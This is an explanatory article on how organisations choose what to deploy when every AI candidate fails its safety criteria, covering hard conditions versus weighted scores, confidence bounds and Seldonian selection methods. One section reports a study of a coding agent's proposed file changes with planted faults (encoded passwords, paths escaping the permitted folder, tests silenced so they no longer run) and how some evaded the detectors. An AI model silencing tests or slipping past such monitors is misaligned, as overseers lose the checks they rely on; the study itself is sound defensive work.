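# Choosing what to deploy when no AI model or system meets the safety criteria

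## The decision left when every candidate fails

Organisations that use AI in consequential work usually test a system against written safety criteria before deploying it on real cases. A hospital may require that a model for sorting patient messages miss very few emergencies. A government department may set a minimum accuracy for a service that advises the public. Where several models or systems compete for the same job, the organisation rejects the ones that fail and picks the one it prefers from the rest. Sometimes all of them fail. The organisation must then choose between the old system, a simpler one, people without AI, a failed system under restrictions, and nothing at all, while new cases keep arriving.

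*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 set-ups, from keyword rules to large language models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 2,000 archived text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians had judged that 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. To meet the benchmark for sorting without a physician, which was fixed in advance, a set-up had to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of the harmless messages. None of the set-ups met it, and neither did any of 217 ways of pooling their verdicts or 156 ways of running two in sequence. A care network that had planned to buy the winner would have found that none qualified. Newer models have come out since, so these scores will become outdated.

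### The terms, and a hospital

A hypothetical hospital receives 2,000 patient messages a day. About 100 of them (5%) are urgent, and the hospital wants a model that will move those to the front of the queue. It has three *candidates*, A, B and C. A candidate is a model or system that an organisation is considering deploying.

The tests that a candidate must pass before deployment make up the *gate*. The hospital's gate has one test, which requires 95% confidence that the model misses under 1% of urgent messages. This is a *hard condition*, meaning that a candidate that fails it can't be deployed, however well it does elsewhere. On 1,000 urgent test messages, A misses 12, B misses 15 and C misses 9. All three fail. A and B miss more than 1% of the messages, and C's observed rate of 0.9% is too close to the limit for a sample of this size to give 95% confidence. The candidates that pass a gate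 form the *eligible set*, and the hospital's is empty.

An older model already sorts the messages. It is the *incumbent*, the system in use when the candidates are tested. It met a looser criterion of 2% when the hospital installed it, but it fails the new one. Nurses could also read every message themselves, accurately but slowly. A simpler or older arrangement of this kind, which can do the work if no candidate is deployed, is the *baseline*.

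A limit of 1% allows one missed urgent message a day, and the old limit of 2% allowed two. If the test messages resemble the real ones, A would miss about 1.2 a day, B 1.5 and C 0.9.

The *fallback* is whatever runs when the eligible set is empty, and a decision to run nothing counts as one. The term also covers whatever takes over when a running system leaves its *operating envelope*, the stated limits on users, tasks, actions, volume, conditions and time within which it may run. For example, the hospital might let C sort messages only from adults, in the daytime, for one month. Engineers often use "fallback" more narrowly. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, uses it for a step within a single request, where a doubtful case passes from the main model to a simpler one, then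 to fixed rules, and finally to a person. Replacing the model for all later requests is a rollback.

### A selection rule with no answer

The usual way to choose has two steps, testing and then ranking. Write K for the set of candidates and h₁ to hₙ for the hard conditions, each equal to 1 when a candidate x meets it and 0 when it does not. The eligible set is then

E = { x in K : h₁(x) = h₂(x) = … = hₙ(x) = 1 }

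and the rule is to deploy the x in E with the highest usefulness U(x), where U may stand for accuracy, speed, low cost or some mixture. When E is empty, no member of it has the highest U, and the rule picks out nothing. Software that applies the rule will stop with an error or return whatever default its programmer put in. A committee that applies it will have to improvise.

Published versions of the rule vary in how carefully they handle the case where no candidate qualifies. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies routers, programs that send each request to one of several language models. The operator wants the cheapest router that keeps errors below one limit and answers at least a set share of requests. If no router meets both requirements, the operator defers. In trials on 19 families of tasks, the simple rule deferred in about 8% of decisions,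 and one of the more cautious procedures deferred in 28%. The paper's cost figures cover only the routers that go into service, so they leave out the cost of deferral, when users' requests would still need answers.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing among ready-made models for a robot or vehicle whose sensors and computer are already fixed. A model must be able to work from those sensors and respond in time, and no benchmark score can make up for failing either test. When no model passes, the procedure reports the limiting constraints "rather than forcing a choice". The owner then knows what needs to change, but the procedure doesn't identify what to use in the meantime.

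Sharma and Shah (2026) give a fuller list of options in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed design for managing AI agents that they have not tested experimentally. When no candidate qualifies, their control software may report that nothing is feasible, ask for clarification, relax preferences that were explicitly soft, ask a human to approve an exception, or terminate, but it "must not silently convert a hard rule into a penalty".

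The hospital example shows why they forbid that. Suppose the hospital stopped rejecting candidates that exceed the 1% limit and instead subtracted points for each missed message. Some candidate would always have the highest total, and if the three were otherwise alike, it would be C. The record would then show a ranking instead of the finding that no model is good enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) takes its title from a related problem with weighted scores, which can let a strong result on one test offset a failure on another.

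### What an organisation can do

Most of the options below can be combined with another. An *exception*, or waiver, is permission to deploy a system that does not meet the safety criteria. It should have a *sign-off*, the recorded approval of a named person or body with authority to accept the risk.

| Option | What runs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy nothing | Nothing new; a running service stops | Users go without the service |
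| Keep the incumbent | The system already in place | A known failure continues |
| Return to an earlier version | An older version, after it passes the current tests if the organisation insists on *validated rollback* | Later improvements are lost, and the old version may fail too |
| Use a simpler system or people alone | The baseline | Slower or narrower service, and more staff time |
| Run a candidate within limits | A failed candidate inside an operating envelope | Some risk remains, and somebody must enforce the limits |
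| Grant an exception | A system that failed the gate | Users bear a risk that the gate was there to block |
| Repair and retest | One of the arrangements above, in the meantime | Time and money, with no certainty of a pass |
| Change the criteria | Whatever passes the new gate | Weaker protection, if the old criteria were right |

Keeping the system already deployed deserves suspicion because it is what happens when nobody makes a decision. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the keep rule. In the paper's experiments, the rule left programs running after tests had shown they were unsafe.

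The baseline can also be risky if it is untested. SE-ML's catalogue entry warns that an untested fallback which comes into use under pressure is "worse than no fallback at all". This applies to people as well as software. Nurses who have not worked through a full day's messages since the hospital installed its model are an untested fallback, even if each of them is good at recognising an emergency.

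Limits can create more work than they first appear to. Besides the benchmark that every set-up failed, Basu and colleagues had set a second target, for tools whose flagged messages go to a clinician. Two set-ups met it, but one flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages and the other 878. At the invented hospital's volume of 2,000 messages a day, clinicians would have to read roughly 1,460 or 1,760 of them, which would take only somewhat less time than reading them all.

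US federal agencies have lately worked through much of the table in practice. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave them a year to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to discontinue uses that did not comply, apart from small certified pilots and uses with a written waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did when the year ran out in April 2026:

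- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment.
- The Department of Energy had one of the only waivers, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, which excused it from independent review.
- The Department of Energy also relabelled two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

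Relabelling belongs in the last row of the table because it leaves the safeguards unchanged but exempts the system from them. The new label may be correct, since a first classification can be wrong, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency relabelled a system to fix an error or to avoid the safeguards. The requirements these agencies failed were also largely procedural, such as impact assessments and appeal routes, so failing them is weaker evidence of how a system behaves than twelve missed emergencies are.

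In Britain, CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model for public bodies, includes some of these options in its review before full operation, which can end in "go live", "limited live", "delay" or "reassess". The operating model also restricts the option in the last row of the table. Departments may raise its minimum accuracy requirements on their own, but need a governance board's approval to lower them.

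### New services and running ones

The consequences of deploying nothing depend on whether a system is already running. If the hospital had never used a model, rejecting A, B and C would leave its patients' care unchanged. They would miss out on faster sorting, which may be a real loss, but nobody would lose a service they relied on.

Losses of this kind are easy to overlook because incident reports don't record them. CDDO's operating model states, without giving figures, that the most common failure in government departments is "not deploying at all", because nobody is sure what counts as good enough. OMB requires agencies to assess the potential impacts of not using AI as well as those of using it.

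The hospital already has a system in use, though, and switching it off would send 2,000 messages a day to nurses, who are slow to get through them. An urgent message that any nurse would recognise might sit unread behind forty routine ones. The gate's only criterion counts missed messages and not late ones, so the nurses would look safest even though a patient with chest pain could be worse off than under the current system.

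Medical regulators have long faced this problem. The US FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) covers devices already on the market that turn out to be faulty or out of compliance. The FDA weighs a device's benefits, its risks and the available alternatives before limiting supply, because removing a device can also hurt patients, for example by causing a shortage. The guidance excludes decisions about whether to allow a new device onto the market. A fault that would keep a new device off the market may not be enough to remove an existing one if patients have no alternative.

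This is a reason to check what would replace the current system before switching it off. It does not justify leaving a failed system alone indefinitely, and it weakens as alternatives improve. If the hospital could bring in enough nurses to clear the queue within the hour, there would be much less reason to keep the old model.

### Shown to be unsafe, or not yet shown to be safe

A candidate fails the gate if the evidence shows it is unsafe, but also if the evidence does not yet show it is safe. The hospital's criterion puts the burden of proof on the model, so doubt counts against it. That is a sensible way to run a gate, but it means the hospital can't tell from a failure alone whether a candidate is unsafe.

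Candidate A missed 12 of the 1,000 test messages, and B missed 15. A model whose true miss rate was exactly 1% would miss 12 or more in about three such tests out of ten, and 15 or more in about one out of twelve. The hospital would need to see at least 16 misses to reject a true rate of 1% or less with the confidence it demands for approval, because only then does the chance fall below one in twenty. By its own standard of proof, then, the hospital has not shown any of the three candidates to be either safe or unsafe, though B is probably worse than C.

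Insufficient evidence against deploying a model also doesn't show that the model is safe. *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (2026) sets out a strict procedure for certifying that the top model on a forecasting leaderboard would be the wrong one to deploy. A case that doesn't meet the standard for certification "is not declared safe", because there was only too little evidence of that particular failure.

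Basu and colleagues report results of both kinds. Their best-balanced single tool caught 59% of hazards, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 67%. The whole interval is far below the 80% benchmark, so the tool failed outright, and testing it on more messages of the same sort would almost certainly confirm that. One of the two set-ups that met the target with clinician review caught 85.5%, just above the 85% floor, with an interval of 79% to 90%. The researchers counted it as meeting the floor because they used the observed figure. Under a criterion like the hospital's, which requires 95% confidence, it would have failed for lack of evidence.

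The difference affects which options are worth the money. More test messages might show that C meets the criteria, if its true miss rate is as low as it looks, and a month of restricted use might supply those messages. For a tool that misses four hazards in ten, further testing of the same version would only give a more precise estimate of its high miss rate.

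## How safety criteria reject a candidate

The hospital's gate has one test, so that result alone determines whether a candidate passes. Most gates have several tests, and the organisation must decide how to combine the results. It can require a candidate to pass every test, or it can weight the results, add them up and accept any candidate whose total reaches a cut-off.

A second hospital, with looser standards than the first, scores a model on three tests. The model catches 98% of urgent messages in English and 50% of those in Spanish, and it sorts 95% of messages within the time limit. Its average score is (98 + 50 + 95) / 3 = 81. If the hospital only requires an average of at least 80, it will deploy a model that misses half of the urgent messages in Spanish. Requiring at least 80 on each test would reject the model.

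Some scoring schemes multiply the results instead of adding them, which makes a low result count for more. The geometric mean of 98, 50 and 95 is 77.5, so the model would now fail. But a model that caught 60% of the Spanish emergencies would score 82 and pass. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting either kind of score only as a summary, alongside hard conditions that the score can't override. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean but caps the score just below the level needed for review whenever a candidate breaks a blocking rule.

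### A trial with planted faults

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on single actions by a coding agent, but the same arithmetic applies to whole models. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases in which the agent proposes to change a file. Half were harmless. The other 87 contained a planted fault (an "injection" in the paper), such as a password disguised by encoding, a path leading out of the permitted folder, or a test altered so that it no longer runs. The right response was to block 63 of these and send 24 to a human reviewer.

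Three detectors examined each case, each returning 1 if it found a problem and 0 if it didn't. The weighted score used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refused a case when the total reached 0.6. Zabolotnii took these figures from a worked example in a software vendor's documentation. The score admitted 56 of the 63 faults that it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. No single weight reaches 0.6, so any fault that set off only one detector got through. The seven faults it blocked had each set off two detectors, for a total of 0.70.

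Hard conditions that used the same detectors blocked all 63. At first they admitted seven of the 24 review cases. They admitted none after Zabolotnii improved the detectors, but this second run reused the cases that had exposed the gaps. The hard conditions also refused two of the 87 harmless changes, while the score refused none.

With a lower cut-off, though, the score made the same decision as the hard conditions in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens. Write wᵢ for the weight of detector i and τ for the total at which the score refuses a case. The two rules agree on every case if and only if

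0 < τ ≤ the smallest wᵢ

provided that each detector fires alone in at least one case. If τ is no larger than the smallest weight, one detector is enough to refuse a case, which is exactly how hard conditions work. If τ is larger than some weight, a case that sets off only that detector scores too little for a refusal, while the hard conditions refuse it. In the vendor's example the smallest weight is 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.6.

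Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the matching condition for scores in which higher is better. The pass mark must exceed the highest total a candidate can reach with a zero on one test. If three tests are worth up to 1 point each and the pass mark is 2.5, a candidate with a zero can't pass because it can score at most 2. Besanson first claimed that such scores always let good results outweigh a veto, but a reviewer found a counterexample. *Right-to-Act* (2026) gives a short proof that a weighted score will admit some case that fails a required condition, but the proof raises the other results as high as it needs to, which isn't always possible when results have a maximum.

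So a weighted score is safe when its numbers make it behave like a set of hard conditions. Writing those conditions down is simpler, though, and otherwise someone who later adjusts a weight could remove a veto without noticing. Both conditions also assume that a failure counts in full, as a zero in Besanson's scores and as a 1 from Zabolotnii's detectors. Neither covers the model that catches half of the Spanish emergencies, because it gets half marks.

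### Faults that no rule can catch

Zabolotnii had written both the cases and the detectors, so the good result for hard conditions needed an outside check. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote 124 new cases from the stated policy without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases. The hard conditions admitted 35 of the 79 planted faults, the tuned score admitted the same 35, and the vendor's version admitted 78.

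Of the 35 apparent lapses, 19 were not real. Two came from a defect in the test set-up, eleven were dummy passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six were outside what the detectors were meant to cover. That leaves 16 out of 62, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). These included passwords split across several lines and new ways of silencing a test. Changing the rule for combining results can't catch such lapses if no detector exists for them.

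A single test can decide whether a candidate is rejected. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working release gate for a marketing assistant, with five requirements covering task completion, context retention, response time, safety and the share of factual answers that cite a source. The gate promotes a version that meets all five, holds one that narrowly fails for engineers to examine, and rejects one if any result falls below 70% of its target. It rejected two versions in 38 test runs. Maiorano recalculated the results without the citation requirement and found that the gate would have promoted both.

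### Good candidates that fail

Adding required tests covers more possible flaws, but each one also gives a good candidate another chance to fail by accident. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates this risk using invented but plausible error rates. A flawed model passes any one test 30% of the time, and a good model fails it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a good model has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 tests. An organisation with three good candidates would then reject all three about a quarter of the time.

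Whether a deployer can stop requiring a candidate to pass every test depends on what the tests measure. Pollanen's 20 tests all measure one requirement imperfectly, so a failure on one may be noise. Requiring 15 passes instead of 20 would keep almost every good model, and 99% of the models that passed would still be good, even if flawed candidates outnumbered good ones by 100 to one. Pollanen keeps requirements that are mandatory in their own right as separate conditions. The second hospital could therefore pool five tests of Spanish messages, but it couldn't let speed make up for poor Spanish.

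An organisation needs far more tests when the tests tend to make the same mistakes. To reach 99% reliability by requiring a pass on every test, it needs 8 tests if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it needs 5,182, and fewer than one in ten good models will pass them all. Sometimes no pass mark can reach the target. In Pollanen's worked example, a team with 12 moderately correlated tests can reach only 94% reliability, even if it requires a pass on all 12. Any higher target is infeasible under this method, and the team needs better tests or a lower target, since a different candidate wouldn't help.

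### Results that are unknown

A test can also end without a result. Suppose the second hospital had no Spanish messages to test on. If it averaged the other two results, the model's score would rise from 81 to 96.5, because the average would leave out the test the model would have failed.

*Trust Is Not a Score* allows three outcomes for each hard condition (pass, fail and unknown), and an unknown blocks the action just as a failure does. An organisation may leave out a condition only if its written policy records why the condition doesn't apply. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies the same rule to legal and ethical requirements, so nobody may mark an item as satisfied because data is missing. Without such a rule, a developer could pass a gate by skipping the difficult tests.

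The rule can reject candidates for reasons that have nothing to do with them. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 publicly available AI agents from 0 to 7, using language models as judges. It could not settle the level of 12 agents because the judges lacked evidence on a required item. The evidence for every missing item was in the published code or documentation, but the researchers' own software had left it out of the files that the judges read. The paper reported the lower end of the possible range, which put nine agents at zero. If it had ignored the unknown items, only one agent would have been at zero.

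A gate should still block on an unknown by default, since the alternative is to deploy on a guess. But the record should keep unknowns separate from failures, because an assessor can resolve an unknown by opening the missing file, while fixing a failure requires changing the agent. Naik and colleagues plan a finer distinction for their next version, which will leave the level undecided if the judges never saw the evidence and count a failure if the assessors searched for the evidence and did not find it.

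### How many failures a test can tolerate

A test can also be too small to show whether a candidate meets the criteria. To apply its 1% limit with 95% confidence, the first hospital has to calculate the upper 95% bound on the miss rate and check that it is below 1%. This bound is the highest true miss rate at which 5% of tests would still produce as few misses as the hospital observed.

NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the calculation in its statistics handbook. In its example an inspector finds 4 defective items among 20, and the upper bound is 40%, twice the observed rate. (NIST presents it as the top of a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end.) The same method gives these bounds for 1,000 urgent messages:

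| Misses | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Under the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | No |
| 9 (candidate C) | 0.9% | 1.6% | No |
| 12 (candidate A) | 1.2% | 1.9% | No |
| 15 (candidate B) | 1.5% | 2.3% | No |

Only a candidate with four misses or fewer would pass. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half what the hospital allows, would pass only about 44% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a true miss rate of about 0.2%. To reject fewer good models without weakening the protection, the hospital needs more test messages.

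The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. Most published error bars for language models rely on an approximation that works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain never to fail. At the hospital, it would put the upper bound for five misses at 0.87%, so a candidate that fails under the exact method would pass.

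If a test of n cases produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for a true failure rate of p, and that chance equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. The hospital would need about 300 urgent messages without a miss to show a rate under 1%. Stricter limits soon become impractical to test this way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs.

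The value of a clean record also depends on the search for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no adverse events" report to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part, and for how long. If the hospital's reviewers miss the same subtle emergencies as the model, 300 clean results will be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

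### Fixed limits and comparison with the incumbent

The hospital's 1% limit is an absolute criterion, since it stays the same whatever system is running now. A relative criterion requires the candidate to be at least as good as the incumbent, usually within a small margin. A candidate can meet one and fail the other. If the incumbent missed 20 of the same 1,000 messages, candidate C, with nine misses, would be better by more than chance could easily explain. It would meet the relative criterion but still fail the 1% limit. If the incumbent missed only one message, a candidate that missed four would meet the limit, but the results could not show that it was no worse than the incumbent.

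Statisticians call the relative version a non-inferiority test. It assumes the new system is worse by more than the margin unless the evidence shows otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) applies this idea to a model that moves to new data, where nobody yet knows the correct answers. It compares the model with its own earlier test results instead of with an incumbent.

The filter uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. It averages these estimates separately over the old test data and the new data, then tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. It returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive", never "unsuitable", because the sample may have been too small.

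Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 trials on satellite images with a margin of zero. In the roughly 8,400 trials where accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points, the filter never classified the model as suitable. But it was sometimes inconclusive when the model did slightly better on the new data than on the old. Its error guarantee depends on the estimates being accurate on the new data, which is hard to check without the correct answers for that data.

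They also warn that the filter measures average accuracy, so it doesn't suit safety-critical uses where single errors matter. Urgent messages are 5% of the hospital's total, so a model that stopped recognising them altogether would lose at most five percentage points of accuracy.

Either type of criterion can reject every candidate. An absolute limit does this when no available system is good enough. For example, all of Basu and colleagues' set-ups missed the benchmark for sorting patient messages. It can also happen when the test is too small to prove that a good system meets the limit. A relative criterion rejects every candidate when the incumbent is hard to match or the margin is too narrow for the sample size. With a margin of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes only about one time in twenty. If the service is new, there is no incumbent to compare candidates with.

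A wider margin lets more candidates through, but small losses can then add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic model under a margin of five percentage points. Each update made one measure of accuracy 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, and the next update did the same with the measures swapped. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates, the model would be five points worse on both. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They kept it under control by comparing each update with all earlier approved versions instead of only the latest.

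A fixed limit stops this kind of drift, but such limits often come from the incumbent's performance. Maiorano set the marketing assistant's target for completed tasks at 80% after early versions had completed 92% to 95%. A target like that would catch a collapse, but it would still pass a version that had become ten percentage points worse.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses both types of criterion for business software agents. An agent must pass a set share of test cases, for example 95%, and the method also compares it with the baseline case by case. An agent passes a case only if it succeeds in every one of three to five repeated runs, which makes the fixed limit much harder to meet. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on each run would pass only about 90% of cases with five runs each, so it would usually miss a 95% limit.

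## Selection methods that can choose none of the candidates

The usual rule is to pick the most useful candidate that meets the safety criteria, which is impossible when none does. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have designed selection methods that can choose none of the candidates and that limit the chance of selecting an unsafe one. These methods help an organisation decide when to reject all its candidates, but not what to run instead.

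### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues set out one family of these methods in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines what counts as unacceptable behaviour and how small the risk of it must be. The algorithm then trains a model in four steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
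2. It searches for a single candidate using only the first part. The candidate should be good at its job and also likely to pass the test that follows.
3. It tests the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper confidence bound on the unacceptable behaviour.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split is needed because a search through thousands of possible models will turn up some that did well on the first part by luck. The second part had no influence on the search, so it gives a fair test. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), uses 20% of the data for the search and keeps 80% for the test. During the search, the algorithm predicts the bound the test will give and makes that prediction pessimistic. Otherwise, it would often choose a candidate that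 narrowly fails the test.

The hospital has three finished models, so it would use its data to choose a model, not train one. It could use 200 of its 1,000 urgent messages to choose a model and the other 800 to test it. The model would pass if it missed three or fewer of those 800. But a model that misses 1% of urgent messages will miss only about two in 200, so the hospital would be choosing almost at random.

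*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) adapts the method to a list of ready-made candidates. The adapted method finds the candidates that meet every constraint with the required confidence and returns the one with the best estimated performance, or "NO SOLUTION" if none qualify. A buyer still has less control than a developer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has trained.

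### What the guarantee covers

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- D is the data, which would have been somewhat different if the organisation had collected it at another time.
- a is the algorithm, and a(D) is what it returns when given the data D.
- g measures unacceptable behaviour. A value above zero means that the model is unacceptable. For the hospital, g is the model's true miss rate minus 0.01.
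- δ is the highest acceptable probability of returning an unacceptable model. For the hospital it is 0.05.

If the hospital repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with it choosing a model that misses more than 1% of urgent messages. The share of unsafe models among those that pass can be higher than 5%. If a supplier's models all miss 1.5% of urgent messages, few will pass, but every one that does will be unsafe.

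A user may set several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints and a δ of 5% for each, the chance of violating at least one could be as high as 10%.

The amount of data needed depends on how the third step calculates its bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, works for any bounded measure of harm but is very conservative. With 1,000 messages it adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed miss rate, so even a model with no misses would fail the hospital's 1% limit. The hospital can instead use the exact method for yes-or-no results, but many measures of harm aren't yes-or-no. Thomas and colleagues therefore also allow approximations such as Student's t-test, which need less data, and call these versions "quasi-Seldonian" because the guarantee holds only approximately.

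### Why "No Solution Found" is allowed

An algorithm that always had to return a model could not keep the guarantee, because sometimes there is too little data for any model to pass. This would happen if the hospital had only 200 urgent messages. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes the same problem for guarantees of fairness. The user's requirements may also conflict, in which case more data would not help. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page by the Seldonian researchers, gives the example of several common definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together.

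Thomas and colleagues add "No Solution Found" (NSF) to the possible outputs and define g(NSF) ≤ 0, so that returning it never breaks the guarantee. An algorithm that returns NSF whatever the data would then always satisfy the guarantee but be useless, so a designer also aims to return good models as often as possible. Similarly, any gate's record of never admitting an unsafe model means little without a record of how many good ones it rejected.

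The condition g(NSF) ≤ 0 is an untested assumption. Patients will keep sending messages even if no model is chosen, and something has to sort them. Thomas and colleagues say their approach works best where an existing system can stay in use, and may not be viable where some other decision has to be made.

The assumption may be false even where a system can carry on. Suppose the hospital's incumbent misses 2% of urgent messages. Its g is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which is above zero, so it would be rejected as a candidate. Yet if the hospital rejects all three candidates and keeps the incumbent, that outcome counts as safe in the mathematics. The hospital can extend the guarantee to what patients actually get only by testing the incumbent against the same limit.

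### Experiments with grades, insulin and language models

Thomas and colleagues first tried their method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict students' average grades in their first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and UMass puts the gap between the two errors at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then required the gap to be at most 0.05 points, with 95% confidence. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms met this limit and never returned NSF.

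That experiment included so many students that it hardly tested the algorithms' ability to return no solution. A second experiment, of 250 trials, varied the amount of data. The task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, separately for each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution when data was scarce, and returned a solution more often as the data grew. Two existing methods designed for fairness always returned a model, and each violated at least one of the definitions.

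The third experiment compared two algorithms that adjust the rule for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. It used a detailed simulator of human metabolism, and neither algorithm was meant for real patients. The new rule was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than the existing rule did. A standard algorithm often broke this condition, even though its scoring penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1.5%. It kept the existing rule until it had enough evidence for a change, which took between one and five months of simulated data.

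Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model to score well on helpfulness while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit, then tested it on held-out prompts. With δ set at 10%, the smallest model was safe in all 30 trials. This is only just enough to support the guarantee, since this many safe results put the failure rate below about 10%.

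Every candidate in those trials also passed the safety test, so the method never returned NSF, and the trials don't show how well it rejects a bad model. The harmfulness scores came from another model trained on people's judgements, so the guarantee covers only those scores, which may miss some real harm. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes users' prompts stay much the same after deployment.

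Ready-made systems have done worse in tests of this kind. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) tested 25 publicly available controllers for simulated robots. A controller passed if the test established with 99% confidence that it would break the safety rule in at most 1% of situations. Six passed. On the hardest task, keeping a humanoid robot from falling, none of the four controllers passed.

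The researchers' own method trains a controller, searches for situations in which it fails, adds those to the training set and repeats the process. If it runs out of computing time, it returns "no solution found". It produced a controller that passed the humanoid test. But a simulator needs only computing time to generate new situations, whereas the hospital has to wait for patients to write in.

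### Testing several candidates on the same data

A Seldonian algorithm tests one candidate, but an organisation with several will often want to test them all. Testing more candidates raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by treating selection as a set of statistical tests.

They start with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the score above which it flags a message as urgent. Their method works equally well for a list of separate models. For each of N options, the null hypothesis (what the tester assumes until the evidence contradicts it) is that the option is unsafe. The tester then calculates a p-value, which for the hospital is the probability that a model with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would do at least as well on the test. For a model with m misses among 1,000 urgent messages,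 this is

p = Pr(Bin(1000, 0.01) ≤ m)

where Bin(1000, 0.01) is the number of misses in 1,000 messages if each has a 1% chance of being missed. A small p-value is evidence that the model is safe.

With a single candidate, the hospital would accept a p-value of 0.05 or less. With N candidates, the simplest adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, divides that threshold by N. The hospital has three candidates, so each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. The last two rows of the table show what a better model would need.

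| Model | Misses in 1,000 | p-value | Passes if tested alone (0.05)? | Passes as one of three (0.0167)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.79 | No | No |
| B | 15 | 0.95 | No | No |
| C | 9 | 0.46 | No | No |
| Better model | 4 | 0.029 | Yes | No |
| Still better model | 3 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |

The method returns every option that passes. For the hospital, this set is empty with or without the correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option in the set is safe, so when some options pass, the organisation can choose whichever it finds most useful, even if it judges usefulness on the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the highest risk in an empty set as minus infinity, so an empty result always satisfies the guarantee, just as NSF does.

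Suppose the hospital tested three models with true miss rates just over 1% and independent errors. Without the correction, at least one would pass about 8% of the time, more than the 5% the hospital allows. The correction lowers this to 3%. With 13 such models, the number Basu and colleagues tested, at least one would pass almost a third of the time without the correction.

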